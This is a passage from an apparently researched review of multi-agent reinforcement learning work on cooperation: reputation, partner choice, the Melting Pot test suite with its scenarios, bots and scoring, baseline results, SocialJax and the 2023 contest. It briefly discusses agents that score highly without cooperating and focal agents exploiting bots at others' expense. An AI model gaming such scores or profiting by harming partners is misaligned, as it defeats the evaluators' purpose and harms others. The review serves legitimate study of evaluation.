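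The advantage in reward was large but temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant benefit from the silly rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the benefit in the sixth was not significant after correcting for the ten tests. With 15 populations for each rule, their test statistics correspond to gaps of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations in the group's total reward.

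The researchers also took agents out of training and tested each one alone in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Those trained with the silly rule were quicker to zap the marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. In the full game everyone's behaviour affects everyone else's, so testing agents alone helps support the explanation that the silly rule improved their skills. The correlations give less clear support. Under the important rule, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79), but under the silly rule the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant.

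However, this world isn't a social dilemma, because berries are plentiful and each agent would be better off avoiding the poison whatever the others did. The taboo helps agents learn something that is already in their interest, which is easier than getting them to give something up for the group. The 15-point reward also removes the second-order free-rider problem by rewarding agents for punishing offenders. The result is good evidence that enforcement is a skill that takes practice, but it doesn't show that silly rules would help a group in Clean Up. Köster and colleagues also tested only one silly rule, and with each further rule the group would lose more by punishing harmless behaviour.

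### Reputation in human and artificial groups

Reputation can support cooperation without anyone giving up reward to punish others. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared artificial agents with 120 people who played Clean Up in groups of five. In the identifiable condition, each player had their own colour and could see how much everyone had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, all the other players looked the same, and each person saw only their own contribution. Each group played seven episodes in each condition, and participants earned half a penny per point.

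The artificial agents had an intrinsic motive to keep up with the group:

$$r_i = -\alpha\,\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},\,0) - \beta\,\max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar c,\,0)$$

Here $c_{\text{self}}$ is the amount the agent has cleaned recently and $\bar c$ is the group's average. The formula has the same form as inequity aversion, but it compares contributions instead of rewards. The weights were between 2.4 and 3.0 for $\alpha$ and between 0.16 and 0.20 for $\beta$, so an agent was penalized about fifteen times as much for cleaning less than the average as for cleaning more.

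If one agent removes 5 units of waste and the other four remove none, the average is 1. With weights in the middle of those ranges, each idle agent loses 2.7 and the cleaner loses about 0.7. If nobody cleans, nobody loses anything, so the motive can't start the cleaning by itself. But agents act randomly early in training, and as soon as one happens to clean, the others are under pressure to follow. By the end of training, the intrinsic reward was small compared with the reward from apples. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a newer account of the same experiment, therefore interprets this intrinsic reward as a nudge that helps agents discover cleaning.

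When they were identifiable, both people and agents cleaned more, earned more, took turns at the river more often and stuck less to separate territories. The table shows the share of the variation in each measure that identifiability accounts for, after setting aside differences between groups (partial eta squared, calculated from the published test statistics).

| Measure | Change when identifiable | Agents | People |
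|---|---|---|---|
| Amount cleaned | Higher | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Group's total reward | Higher | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Turn-taking | Higher | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Territoriality | Lower | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The model correctly predicts the direction of every change, but identifiability explains much less of people's behavior than of the agents', especially in turn-taking. Part of this gap may exist because trained agents behave more consistently than people.

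The match on cleaning is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the anonymous condition corrupted the information about contributions that the artificial agents' intrinsic motive relies on, so they were almost bound to cooperate less. Turn-taking is a better test because the formula has no term for it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than dividing up the river. An agent in the orchard can tell when to go and clean because it sees a cleaner come back to eat and the apples thin out soon afterwards. But agents that wander at random almost never stay within five separate territories long enough to discover the benefit of dividing the river.

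The human result also has more than one possible explanation. The identifiable condition changed both the players' colours and the information on contributions, so it can't show which of the two mattered. Punishment may also have played a part, since players could spend 4 points to take 40 from somebody else, and a free rider who stands out is easier to punish. Hughes and colleagues don't claim that concern for reputation necessarily made people cooperate. They argue that other motives, including inequity aversion and the imitation of niceness, would not predict the effect of anonymity because those motives don't depend on knowing which player is which. They base this on how the methods work and did not test those agents under both conditions.

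The agents also have to start with the rule that cleaning earns a good reputation. Hughes and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that the norm-learning agents of Vinitsky and colleagues might remove it, provided that some form of selection between groups eliminates norms that benefit no one.

### Choosing partners

A selfish agent benefits more from a good reputation if others use reputation to decide whom to deal with. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), every agent looks at the others' reputations at the start of each episode and picks a partner for the next ten rounds. Several agents can pick the same partner, and that partner can't refuse any of them.

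With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, a defector that picks an unconditional cooperator earns 50 over the ten rounds, and nothing more if nobody picks it. A cooperator earns 30 with a cooperative partner of its own choice and another 30 from every cooperator that picks it, so being picked by one cooperator puts it ahead with 60. The ban on refusals is a weakness because a cooperator picked by a defector earns nothing from those ten rounds unless it has learned to defect against partners with a bad reputation.

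*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) compared letting agents choose their partners with pairing them at random, over 14 runs. With random pairing, agents quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. When they could choose, the population went through several phases with different dominant strategies, and after about 15,000 episodes the agents mostly cooperated. Partner choice gives selfish agents a reason to avoid defectors, so no agent has to give up reward to punish them for the good of the group.

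Seeing reputations doesn't seem to be enough without such an incentive. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied indirect reciprocity, in which an agent gives up some reward by cooperating now so that others will treat it well later. Reputation alone did not lead learning agents to cooperate, but it did when combined with intrinsic rewards. As with gifting, the loss is immediate, while the benefit depends on what others have learned. Here, they must have learned to respond to reputations.

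Partner choice also suits some dilemmas better than others. Two agents can stop interacting with each other, but in Clean Up everyone eats from the same orchard, so cleaners can't stop a free rider from benefiting. All these methods also need lasting identities, because an agent that could return under a new name or colour would escape its record.

### Reputation among language models

Language models can read and write about each other's conduct, so a designer doesn't have to reduce reputation to a number. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) introduces RepuNet, a system that prompts language-model agents to handle reputations instead of relying on fixed rules or formulas. Both the agents' reputations and the network connecting them change over time. The paper reports that RepuNet effectively prevents the collapse of cooperation seen in groups of such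 agents.

That result is more hopeful than CoopEval's, where reputation helped least of the four mechanisms. One possible reason is that RepuNet's network can change, which may give a bad reputation more lasting consequences, as partner choice did for the reinforcement learners. In CoopEval, the models changed partners every round regardless of their partners' records.

Another possible explanation is that prompting a model to judge how others behave suggests to it that it should behave well too, even if nobody acts on the judgements. One could test this by keeping the prompts but shuffling the records, so that each agent had another agent's reputation. If the models still cooperated, the wording of the prompts would explain the cooperation.

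## How does Melting Pot test cooperation with strangers?

Most of the reinforcement learning results described so far come from agents playing with the partners they trained with. High rewards in such tests can mislead, because agents that learn together adapt to one another's behavior. Six agents in Clean Up may learn to spend all their time eating because the seventh always cleans. If one of the six is moved to another group, it may keep waiting for another agent to clean. This is an example of overfitting, where a system does well on what it trained on but badly on anything new. Researchers check for overfitting in image classifiers by testing them on images that weren't used in training.

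A similar test is laborious to build for an agent that acts alone, because each new environment takes about as much work as a new computer game. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that it takes less work with several agents. Each agent is part of the others' environment, so replacing an agent's partners creates a new task in the same world.

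A manufacturer of self-driving cars, for example, can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars therefore have to cope with unfamiliar drivers and also drive in a way that would still work if every car drove the same way.

### Known worlds, unknown partners

In Melting Pot, a substrate is the physical world of a game, including its map, objects and rules. A background population is a set of pre-trained agents, or bots. The agents under test are the focal population. Leibo and colleagues call the combination of a substrate and a background population a scenario.

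Researchers can train focal agents in the substrate by any method, and may give them their co-players' rewards and observations during training, but can't train them with the background bots. In a scenario, the agents stop learning and see only what the game normally shows them. In most substrates this is an image of 11 by 11 squares, covering nine rows in front of the agent and one behind. An agent whose policy has a memory can still adjust to its partners during an episode, based only on what it sees them do.

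These rules suit some of the earlier methods better than others. An inequity-averse agent needs other agents' rewards only while it is learning, to calculate its guilt or envy. If its policy also takes those rewards as an input, it will lose that input in the test. Payments and contracts are harder to use in the test, since most substrates give an agent no way to pay a stranger.

### The main score

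The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal agents. For a scenario with $N$ players, $m$ of them focal, it is

$$\bar R_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb E[R_i]$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of player $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if that player is focal and 0 if it is a bot. The average $\mathbb E$ is over chance events in the game and the random choice of agents and bots.

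For example, one Clean Up scenario puts four focal agents with three bots that eat apples and never clean. Suppose that in one episode the focal agents collect 60, 40, 20 and 0 apples, and each bot collects 100. The focal per-capita return is $120/4 = 30$, and the bots' 300 apples don't count. It would also be 30 if each focal agent had collected 30 apples. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Melting Pot 2.0* that the score doesn't reflect how rewards are distributed.

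### Residents, visitors and copies

The mix of focal agents and bots determines what a scenario tests. The table shows three modes, with an example of each from Clean Up.

| Mode | Players | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | More focal agents than bots | Whether the group's cooperation survives a few strangers | Four focal agents and three bots that never clean |
| Visitor | More bots than focal agents | Whether an agent can recognise what the majority does and respond well | Three focal agents and four bots that take turns cleaning and eating |
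| Universalization | Copies of one focal agent | What happens if everybody behaves like this agent | Seven copies of the same agent |

In the visitor example, the bots all clean together and then all eat together, so the focal agents do best by cleaning while the bots eat. In one version the bots eat first, and an agent that decides too early that they will never clean may itself stop cleaning or start punishing them.

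Universalization involves no strangers, so researchers could train agents for it directly. Leibo and colleagues included it because it helps explain why a population fails. The 2022 rules define only the resident and visitor modes, but some 2021 scenarios also had equal numbers of focal agents and bots.

Melting Pot is also designed to penalise a fixed division of labour. Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up, and two learn always to clean while five learn always to eat. This works during training because all seven take part in every episode. In a scenario, the software draws an agent at random for each focal place, and can draw the same one more than once. With four focal places, the chance of drawing no cleaner is $(5/7)^4$, or about 26 per cent, and then nobody cleans unless the bots do. In universalization mode, copies of one agent fill all seven places, and the chance that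 this agent is an eater is 71 per cent.

Leibo and colleagues want agents that can do any of the jobs and choose one based on what the others are doing. This standard makes sense for self-driving cars, which may meet anyone on the road. It is less fair to a team whose owner decides which agents work together, since specialists can be more efficient.

### How designers make the bots

The bots determine what kinds of strangers the focal agents meet. Designers make them in three steps: specification, training and quality control.

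A designer decides how a bot should behave, then finds a reward that produces that behaviour. The software registers events such as a player eating an apple or zapping another player, and the designer can reward a bot directly for any of them. A bot that earns reward for cleaning learns to clean much more easily than a focal agent, which has to discover that cleaning is useful from the apples it gets itself.

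A single reward is often not enough to train a bot whose behaviour depends on what others do. Designers then use a "puppet", a network trained to pursue several simple goals. During training, the goal changes at random intervals. In the game, a short hand-written script chooses the goal. In Clean Up, for example, a script can make a bot clean only while other agents are cleaning.

In one 2021 scenario, six focal agents play with a bot that cleans the river only while at least two others do. The focal agents do best when two of them keep cleaning alongside the bot, even though two cleaners are usually enough. If one of them goes back to the apples because the bot has joined in, the bot stops too, and the remaining cleaner can't keep up with the pollution.

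Designers can also make bots to test a skill that no existing agent has. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, two agents have to guard the two entrances to a room of apples, and each has to trust the other not to overharvest. Agents in earlier work seldom learned this, so Leibo and colleagues trained bots with a penalty for crossing the middle of the room. Each bot learned to stay on its own side, guard the entrance there and harvest its half sustainably. The bots are good partners for an agent that understands trust, even though they have no general understanding of it themselves.

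Because the bots will also meet strangers, designers train them alongside agents that are likely to resemble the focal ones. For quality control, they run 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, some familiar and some not, and reject any bot that doesn't do what it was trained to do. This check is fairly light, since a fault that appears in one episode in twenty would go unnoticed about 60 per cent of the time in ten episodes and 21 per cent in thirty. A new focal population may also behave in ways that none of the bots did during the check.

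### The "in the matrix" games

One family of substrates turns matrix games into gridworlds. Agents pick up objects that represent moves, such as "cooperate" and "defect", and when one agent zaps another with an interaction beam, the two play a round. The objects that each agent carries determine how strongly it commits to each move. If an agent has $\rho_i$ objects of type $i$, the weight on that move is

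$$v_i = \frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}$$

and its reward is $v^{\top} A\, w$, where $w$ lists the partner's weights and $A$ is the payoff table of the matrix game.

In the 2022 version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, and each agent starts with one object of each type. Suppose one agent picks up three more cooperate objects and its partner picks up three more defect objects. The first now has four cooperate objects and one defect object, so it puts a weight of 0.8 on cooperating, while its partner puts 0.2 on cooperating. The first agent's reward is

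$$0.8\times0.2\times3 + 0.8\times0.8\times0 + 0.2\times0.2\times5 + 0.2\times0.8\times1 = 0.84$$

and its partner's is 3.84. Two agents that each picked up three cooperate objects would get 2.76, and two that each picked up three defect objects would get 1.56. The encounter is therefore still a Prisoner's Dilemma, though a milder one than the original.

Agents can't see what others are carrying. They have to watch what a partner picks up, or learn from earlier rounds. In the two-player version, trained agents usually meet more than 50 times in an episode, which gives them time to work out what kind of partner they have. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the best response varies a great deal:

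| Partner | Best response |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defect |
| Cooperates, but defects for the rest of the episode after a single defection | Cooperate |
| Plays tit-for-tat but sometimes defects by mistake | Cooperate and forgive the mistakes |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | Defect until the partner starts cooperating, then cooperate |

The focal agent doesn't know which partner it has. Defecting once to test whether a partner will tolerate it can ruin the episode if the partner never forgives. An agent that always cooperates avoids this risk, but is exploited by the partner that cooperates only after being punished.

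In an eight-player version, agents can also choose their partners. In one scenario, six focal agents share the map with two bots that always defect. The focal agents do well if they cooperate with each other and either avoid the bots or defect against them, so they need to keep track of which players are the bots.

### Allelopathic Harvest

Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game that Vinitsky and colleagues used to study norms, tests whether an agent will follow a convention that it doesn't prefer. The field has 348 plants, starting with 116 each of red, green and blue. If $b$ plants have the same colour, each unripe one ripens with probability $5\times10^{-6}\,b$ per step. A field of unripe plants therefore produces about 0.20 ripe berries per step when the three colours are equally common, and three times as many, about 0.61, when all the plants have the same colour.

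In one visitor scenario, four focal agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. A red berry is worth 2 to each focal agent and any other berry is worth 1, so the focal agents would be best off with an entirely red field, but they are too few to create one. If they keep planting red and keep a quarter of the field red, the field produces only about 0.38 berries per step, of which 0.04 are red. Assuming everyone eats an equal share of each colour, a focal agent then earns about 31 per cent less than it would in an all-green field, so the focal agents do better by planting green.

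A resident scenario calls for almost the opposite behaviour. Fourteen focal agents, most of which prefer red, play with two bots that plant either red or green. If the bots plant a colour other than the one the group has settled on, the focal agents should zap them to limit the damage. Together, the two scenarios would be a hard test for Vinitsky and colleagues' norm-learning agents, because of the problem with fixed classifiers described earlier.

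### Territory

In Territory, agents have to settle who owns which walls. Each agent claims walls by painting them in its own colour, either by touching them or by throwing paint up to two squares. In the 2022 version, the paint dries after 25 steps, and each wall then has a 1 per cent chance per step of giving its owner a reward. Agents can paint over each other's walls. They can also fire a zapping beam, and two hits permanently destroy a wall, or remove a player for the rest of the episode and leave all its walls unclaimed.

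There are three maps. In Open, nine agents start close together, away from the walls. In Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms, which suggests an obvious way to divide the map. In Inside Out, five agents start around a maze that changes every episode, so they can't rely on borders learned in training.

In Rooms, a peaceful division of territory can break down. An agent that shoots its way into a neighbour's room may gain some walls, but it destroys others and leaves its own room unguarded. Its other neighbours then have a reason to invade, and the fighting can spread. One resident scenario tests this with an aggressive bot. The bot got no reward for zapping but trained alongside agents that did, so it learned to fight while still pursuing territory. Focal agents that have learned to share the map but not to defend themselves will do badly against it.

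Two further scenarios use bots that do nothing. In the first, eight focal agents share the map with one idle bot, and an agent that takes over the bot's room may end up with more territory than it can defend. In the second, one focal agent plays with eight idle bots and could claim a very large area. Agapiou and colleagues recommend reading the two results together, because a population that does well with one idle bot but badly with eight probably did not detect that the single bot was idle.

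### Effects on the bots

The main score doesn't include the strangers' rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example above, a focal agent that defects against a cooperative bot gets 3.84 instead of 2.76, while the bot gets 0.84 instead of 2.76. Defecting therefore raises the focal score even though it lowers the pair's total.

Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest the average return of the background bots as a secondary measure. A low value can be a sign of harm that the focal agents cause but don't suffer, which in practical applications could be harm to people. Another secondary measure is the equality of the bots' returns, calculated as in the commons experiments of Perolat and colleagues but with negative returns counted as zero. The total return of all players is less suitable as the main score because the suite includes zero-sum games, where that total is always zero.

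Leibo and colleagues calculated both secondary measures for their 2021 agents. The bots usually earned more with prosocial agents, which had trained on the average reward of all players, and the effect on equality was usually small or positive. In Chicken, however, the bots earned far more with prosocial agents but their returns became slightly less equal, probably because only some of them found a prosocial agent to exploit. A high background return can therefore mean that the focal agents are cooperating well or that the bots are exploiting them, so it helps to look at the focal return too.

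### Growth of the suite

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, for two to sixteen players. The 2022 version has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. According to Google DeepMind's release notes, it replaced all the original substrates, scenarios and bots, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, even for games with the same name. For example, the temptation payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 4 in the first version and is 5 in the second, and a claimed wall in Territory started giving rewards after 100 steps in the first version and does so after 25 in the second.

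The 2022 version also added roles, which let players in the same game differ in what they can do, see or like. In a substrate called Daycare, a parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs but can't tell which fruit the child likes. The child knows what it likes but can reach only the shrubs. If the child goes hungry for too long, it has a tantrum, during which the parent earns nothing. Researchers can train agents in every role that a substrate allows, but they don't know in advance which mix of roles a scenario will use.

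Agapiou and colleagues give two reasons for testing social skills this way. First, AI capabilities researchers mostly measure what a system can do alone, and others study its effects on society only after it has been built. Tests with several agents could reveal some of those effects earlier. Second, they argue that human perception, memory and planning are ordinary for a mammal of our size, and that people stand out because of social abilities such as negotiation, reciprocity, teaching and keeping promises. They want to work out how these abilities support human cooperation and build them into AI systems.

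The suite cannot fully test the second argument. Leibo and colleagues left communication and language out of the first version, and the strangers in both versions are programs, not people. The scenarios can show whether an agent reciprocates or follows a convention, but they provide little evidence about whether it can negotiate or make a promise in words.

When Google DeepMind (2021) announced Melting Pot, it planned to maintain the suite and keep adding to it. A June 2024 release added the scenarios and bots from a contest at the 2023 NeurIPS conference (Ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*). According to the release notes, one of the contest's Clean Up scenarios mistakenly used the wrong bot, and one of its Territory scenarios was an exact copy of another. As of September 2025, the latest release listed by Ecosyste.ms was version 2.4.0, from December 2024.

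## How did standard learning algorithms do on these tests?

The first results on Melting Pot's scenarios date from 2021 and 2022 and come from algorithms that are now old. These results are still useful because they compare how selfish and prosocial versions of the same agents do when playing with unfamiliar agents.

### The first baselines

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues tested three algorithms:

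- A3C is a standard method with two parts. An actor picks actions and a critic estimates the return to expect, so the agent can learn to repeat actions that turn out better than expected. The 2022 paper calls its version the actor-critic baseline, or ACB.
- V-MPO was a newer method that had done very well in tasks for a single agent.
- OPRE was the only one of the three made for several agents. It picks one of a set of general strategies, then the actions to carry it out. During training, its critic also sees what the other agents see.

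Each agent trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes. Leibo and colleagues also trained a prosocial version of each algorithm, except in zero-sum games. They trained each version once per substrate, and in 2022 Agapiou and colleagues trained each one three times. With so few runs, small differences between algorithms mean little.

### Prosocial agents among strangers

Prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones overall in both papers, and Leibo and colleagues give two reasons. One is that other agents can exploit them. In their Stag Hunt, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well as the selfish versions during training, but in the scenarios they scored closer to random play. They had trained only with cooperators, so they never learned to deal with a defector. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier, agents that always hunt together get 4 each. If one of them keeps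 hunting beside a stranger that doesn't, it gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by giving up the hunt.

The other reason is that shared rewards make credit assignment harder. Prosocial agents did badly even with their training partners in Collaborative Cooking, where players prepare soup together, and in Chemistry, where players carry molecules to keep reactions going. This suggests that some had become lazy agents.

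In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. The 2022 tests gave the same result. Prosocial agents also did best that year in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest.

Prosocial agents did best in the Stag Hunt in 2022, which is odd because it had been one of the main examples of exploitation a year earlier. The scenarios, the bots and parts of the training had all changed, and we can't tell from the two papers which change mattered. But how much being prosocial hurts an agent probably depends a lot on which bots the designers choose. A trusting agent will score poorly with bots that always defect and better with bots that reciprocate. Both papers conclude that an agent would have to balance self-interest and prosociality according to the situation to do well across the suite.

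### Why the ranking changed

In 2021, V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. In 2022, ACB came first, V-MPO second and OPRE last.

Agapiou and colleagues think the main cause was PopArt, a component that rescales an agent's estimates of its return. Rewards differ greatly in size between substrates and can grow enormously during training. Without rescaling, the same settings can produce huge learning steps in one substrate and tiny ones in another. Only V-MPO had PopArt in 2021, but all three algorithms had it in 2022.

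This explanation is plausible, but Agapiou and colleagues didn't report a test of ACB without PopArt. They had also changed the hardware, retuned the agents and added many scenarios. OPRE may have had another problem in large groups, because it averaged the information about all its co-players. Agapiou and colleagues warn that they didn't tune each algorithm carefully and that the results are only a rough guide to what off-the-shelf methods can do. If a component for rescaling rewards can move an algorithm from last place to first, the ranking is poor evidence of which algorithm learns better social skills.

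None of the algorithms did much better than random in Collaborative Cooking, Capture the Flag or the games based on rock, paper, scissors. Earlier researchers had given agents extra rewards to help them learn to cook, but Agapiou and colleagues left these out to treat every substrate the same way. This partly explains the low cooking scores, because agents rarely discover how to complete a recipe together without the extra rewards.

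### How normalised scores can mislead

Raw returns vary too much between games to average, so both papers rescale them. If $R$ is a population's focal per-capita return in a scenario, its score is

$$\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the returns of the worst and best agents tested there. To give the scale sensible ends, the researchers added two special agents. One acts at random. The other, called an exploiter, is a selfish agent that trains directly on the test scenario and its bots, which the rules forbid for ordinary focal agents. Ideally the random agent would score 0 and the exploiter 1.

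The exploiter sometimes fails. In the Clean Up scenario with three free-riding bots, it did no better than a random agent in 2022. Practising with those bots gives a selfish agent no reason to clean. Suppose, for illustration, that the random agent and the exploiter each collect 5 apples, the best trained population collects 20 per agent, and a well-coordinated group could collect 200 per agent. The trained population would get a perfect score of 1, even though it had made less than 8 per cent of the possible improvement over random play. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within their group might give a better upper limit in such games.

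Exploiters can also fail because the bots are too strong for a beginner to learn from. A population that trains together learns more easily because its members start out equally bad and improve together. In one of the rock, paper, scissors games, ACB exploiters did no better than random in any of five scenarios, but OPRE exploiters did well. The top of the scale can therefore depend on which algorithm is used to set it.

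In the Collaborative Cooking scenarios with a skilled bot, the random agent outscored every trained agent because it mostly stayed out of the bot's way, while the trained agents interfered. A high score in these scenarios therefore doesn't require any ability to cook or cooperate.

Coins has the opposite problem, because the random agent does so badly that every other agent looks good. A player loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of the player's colour, and half the coins are of each colour, so two players that take every coin they can reach both end up near zero. A random agent collects few coins, while its partner may take many of the coins in the random agent's colour, which probably explains the random agent's large negative score.

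Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the random agent gets −100, the trained agents get 0 and the best agent gets 20. The trained agents' score is then $(0+100)/(20+100) \approx 0.83$, although they never cooperate. If the random agent got −10 instead, the same behaviour would score only 0.33. Agapiou and colleagues watched their agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate in Coins, despite their high scores.

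### Later results with held-out partners

If prosocial agents fail because they have trained only with cooperators, one remedy is to give them stranger partners during training. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Distillation*, do this without using the test bots. Their method, BiDist, randomly picks some of the agents in each round of training to stand in for strangers. These stand-ins use separate policies, which change in two alternating phases:

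1. In the forward phase, they learn to imitate the agents being trained. They update only now and then, so they act like earlier versions of those agents.
2. In the reverse phase, they move away from the agents being trained, so they start to prefer different actions.

In Chicken, for example, a population may learn to give way to others. Its agents meet more partners like this in the first phase, but may meet partners that don't give way in the second.

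Feng and colleagues compared BiDist with five other methods in 25 held-out scenarios, five from each of five substrates. BiDist came first in 22 and close to first in the other three. Without the reverse phase, it did much worse in a game where players must agree on a colour, which supports the idea that training with unfamiliar partners helps.

However, Feng and colleagues normalised the scores among the six methods they compared, so a score of 1 means only that a method did best of the six. In Coins, one method came last in all five scenarios, while MAPPO, a common algorithm with no special preparation for strangers, scored between 0.73 and 0.97. This looks much like the earlier problem with Coins, where one very bad agent made the others look good. The comparison is good evidence that BiDist copes better with strangers than the other methods, but not that its agents cooperate.

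The 2023 contest produced a larger set of held-out results, testing 26 submissions in 51 scenarios, according to *Beyond the high score* (2025). Other researchers have relaxed the rules by letting agents train on some of the test scenarios. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), for example, used five scenarios for training and kept one for testing. Agents trained this way have practised with some of the pre-trained partners, which ordinary focal agents don't get to do, so their scores aren't comparable with the official ones.

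### SocialJax

Few research groups have the computing power to train agents for a billion steps in dozens of games. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine games, most of them from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. The games include Clean Up, Coins, three versions of Commons Harvest and a Prisoner's Dilemma modeled on the eight-player version but with fewer players. Agents see a grid of numbers instead of an image.

 

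The speed comes from running thousands of copies of a game at once. A single copy of Clean Up runs at about 1,100 steps per second, slower than the original's 2,700, but 4,096 copies together run at about 610,000. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of Coins take less than 3 hours. They estimate from shorter runs that Melting Pot would take about 150 hours with one common training library and 1,300 with another. The faster version also uses grids instead of images, so some of the gain may not come from the hardware.

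To check that the games are social dilemmas, researchers mixed cooperators, trained on a shared reward, with defectors, trained on their own rewards, and plotted the returns as Schelling diagrams. In Clean Up, Coop Mining and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the incentive to defect was mainly greed, meaning that defectors earned more than cooperators when most others cooperated. In the other six games it was fear, meaning that defectors earned more when most others defected.

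In the diagram for Coins, an agent with a cooperative partner does better by cooperating. This is surprising because, as Agapiou and colleagues point out, the best response to a partner that always cooperates is to take coins of both colours. The selfish agents may simply have been worse at collecting coins. These diagrams, like the earlier ones by Hughes and colleagues, cover only the policies that training produced.

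The table shows the group's total return under four kinds of reward. The altruistic agents have a social value orientation of 90°, and the partial-sharing column shows the best result from three levels of sharing.

| Game | Selfish | Altruistic | Partial sharing | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 255 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 71 | 310 | 323 | 338 |
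| Clean Up | 0 | 1,411 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 648 | 741 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 228 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 53 | 260 | 227 |

In Clean Up, the seven agents did better than under full sharing when each kept a quarter of its own reward and gave an eighth to each of the others. This was their best result, and it leaves a clearer link between an agent's actions and its reward. In Gift Refinement, where tokens triple in number when an agent gives them away, any reduction in sharing lowered the return.

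Too much altruism can also lower the group's return. In Commons Harvest: Open, altruistic agents left more apples on the map than agents with a fully shared reward, but they earned less as a group because they harvested too few. A target of 45° again had little effect in that game, with a return of 68.

SocialJax has no held-out background populations, so these scores measure how well agents do with the partners they trained with. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds hidden rules to two of the games and tests language models on them.

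### Melting Pot games without the scenarios

Other researchers use Melting Pot's substrates but don't test their agents with strangers. Toledo and Prorok (2024) acknowledge this in *CoDreamer*. Their agents learn to predict how their environment will change, practise on those predictions and exchange information with nearby agents. Toledo and Prorok trained them for 500,000 steps in Daycare, Coop Mining and two cooking games, and replaced the individual rewards with the sum of everyone's rewards. CoDreamer clearly beat a version without communication, which beat a standard algorithm.

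This is good evidence that communication helps a team learn from images with little experience. It provides no evidence about social dilemmas, because with a summed reward no agent can gain at the group's expense. In Coop Mining, for example, an agent normally chooses between iron, which it can mine alone, and gold, which gives more reward but requires a reliable partner. With a summed reward, the agents still have to coordinate, but their interests no longer conflict. The results also can't show how the agents would do with strangers, which wouldn't know how to use the messages these agents learned.

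If such a study kept individual rewards, it could show whether a method helps selfish agents start cleaning a river or stop overharvesting, as many experiments in earlier sections did. But only a test with new partners could rule out overfitting.

Some studies use the same worlds to measure something other than cooperation. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains a single network to play characters with different personas. It uses Clean Up, Commons Harvest and the Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether each character's behaviour can be matched to its persona, so a reliably selfish character could pass.

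## Does a high Melting Pot score mean that agents cooperate?

In 2023, a contest at the NeurIPS conference offered $10,000 in prizes for the best Melting Pot scores. Most earlier scores came from researchers studying cooperation, while the contestants were trying to win. The contest therefore also tested whether agents can score well without cooperating with strangers, and some of the best entries scored well this way.

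### The definition and the score

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals while promoting social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. Social welfare here means the total return of all players, including the background bots.

The contest ranked teams by focal per-capita return, averaged over scenarios. This leaves out the bots' returns, so a team could win without promoting social welfare. To reduce this risk, the organisers chose scenarios in which an agent can do well for itself and for the whole group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023), claimed that agents must cooperate in these settings to get a high return. This is a much stronger condition, because a scenario can reward cooperation and still offer a harmful way to score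 just as well.

Teams submitted agents for four games: Clean Up (seven players), Prisoner's Dilemma (eight), Territory: Rooms (nine), and Allelopathic Harvest (sixteen). The contest had three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Teams | Episodes per scenario | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 73 | 4 | 8 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 of the 51 held-out ones | 23 | 20 | 8 |
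| Final evaluation | All 51 held-out ones | 23 | 80 | 8 |

In the first phase, teams could read the bots' code and use the public scenarios however they liked, even for training. In the second, which lasted ten days, they saw only their scores but could keep changing their agents. For the final evaluation, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best one counted. The teams had therefore already received some feedback on nearly a quarter of the final scenarios.

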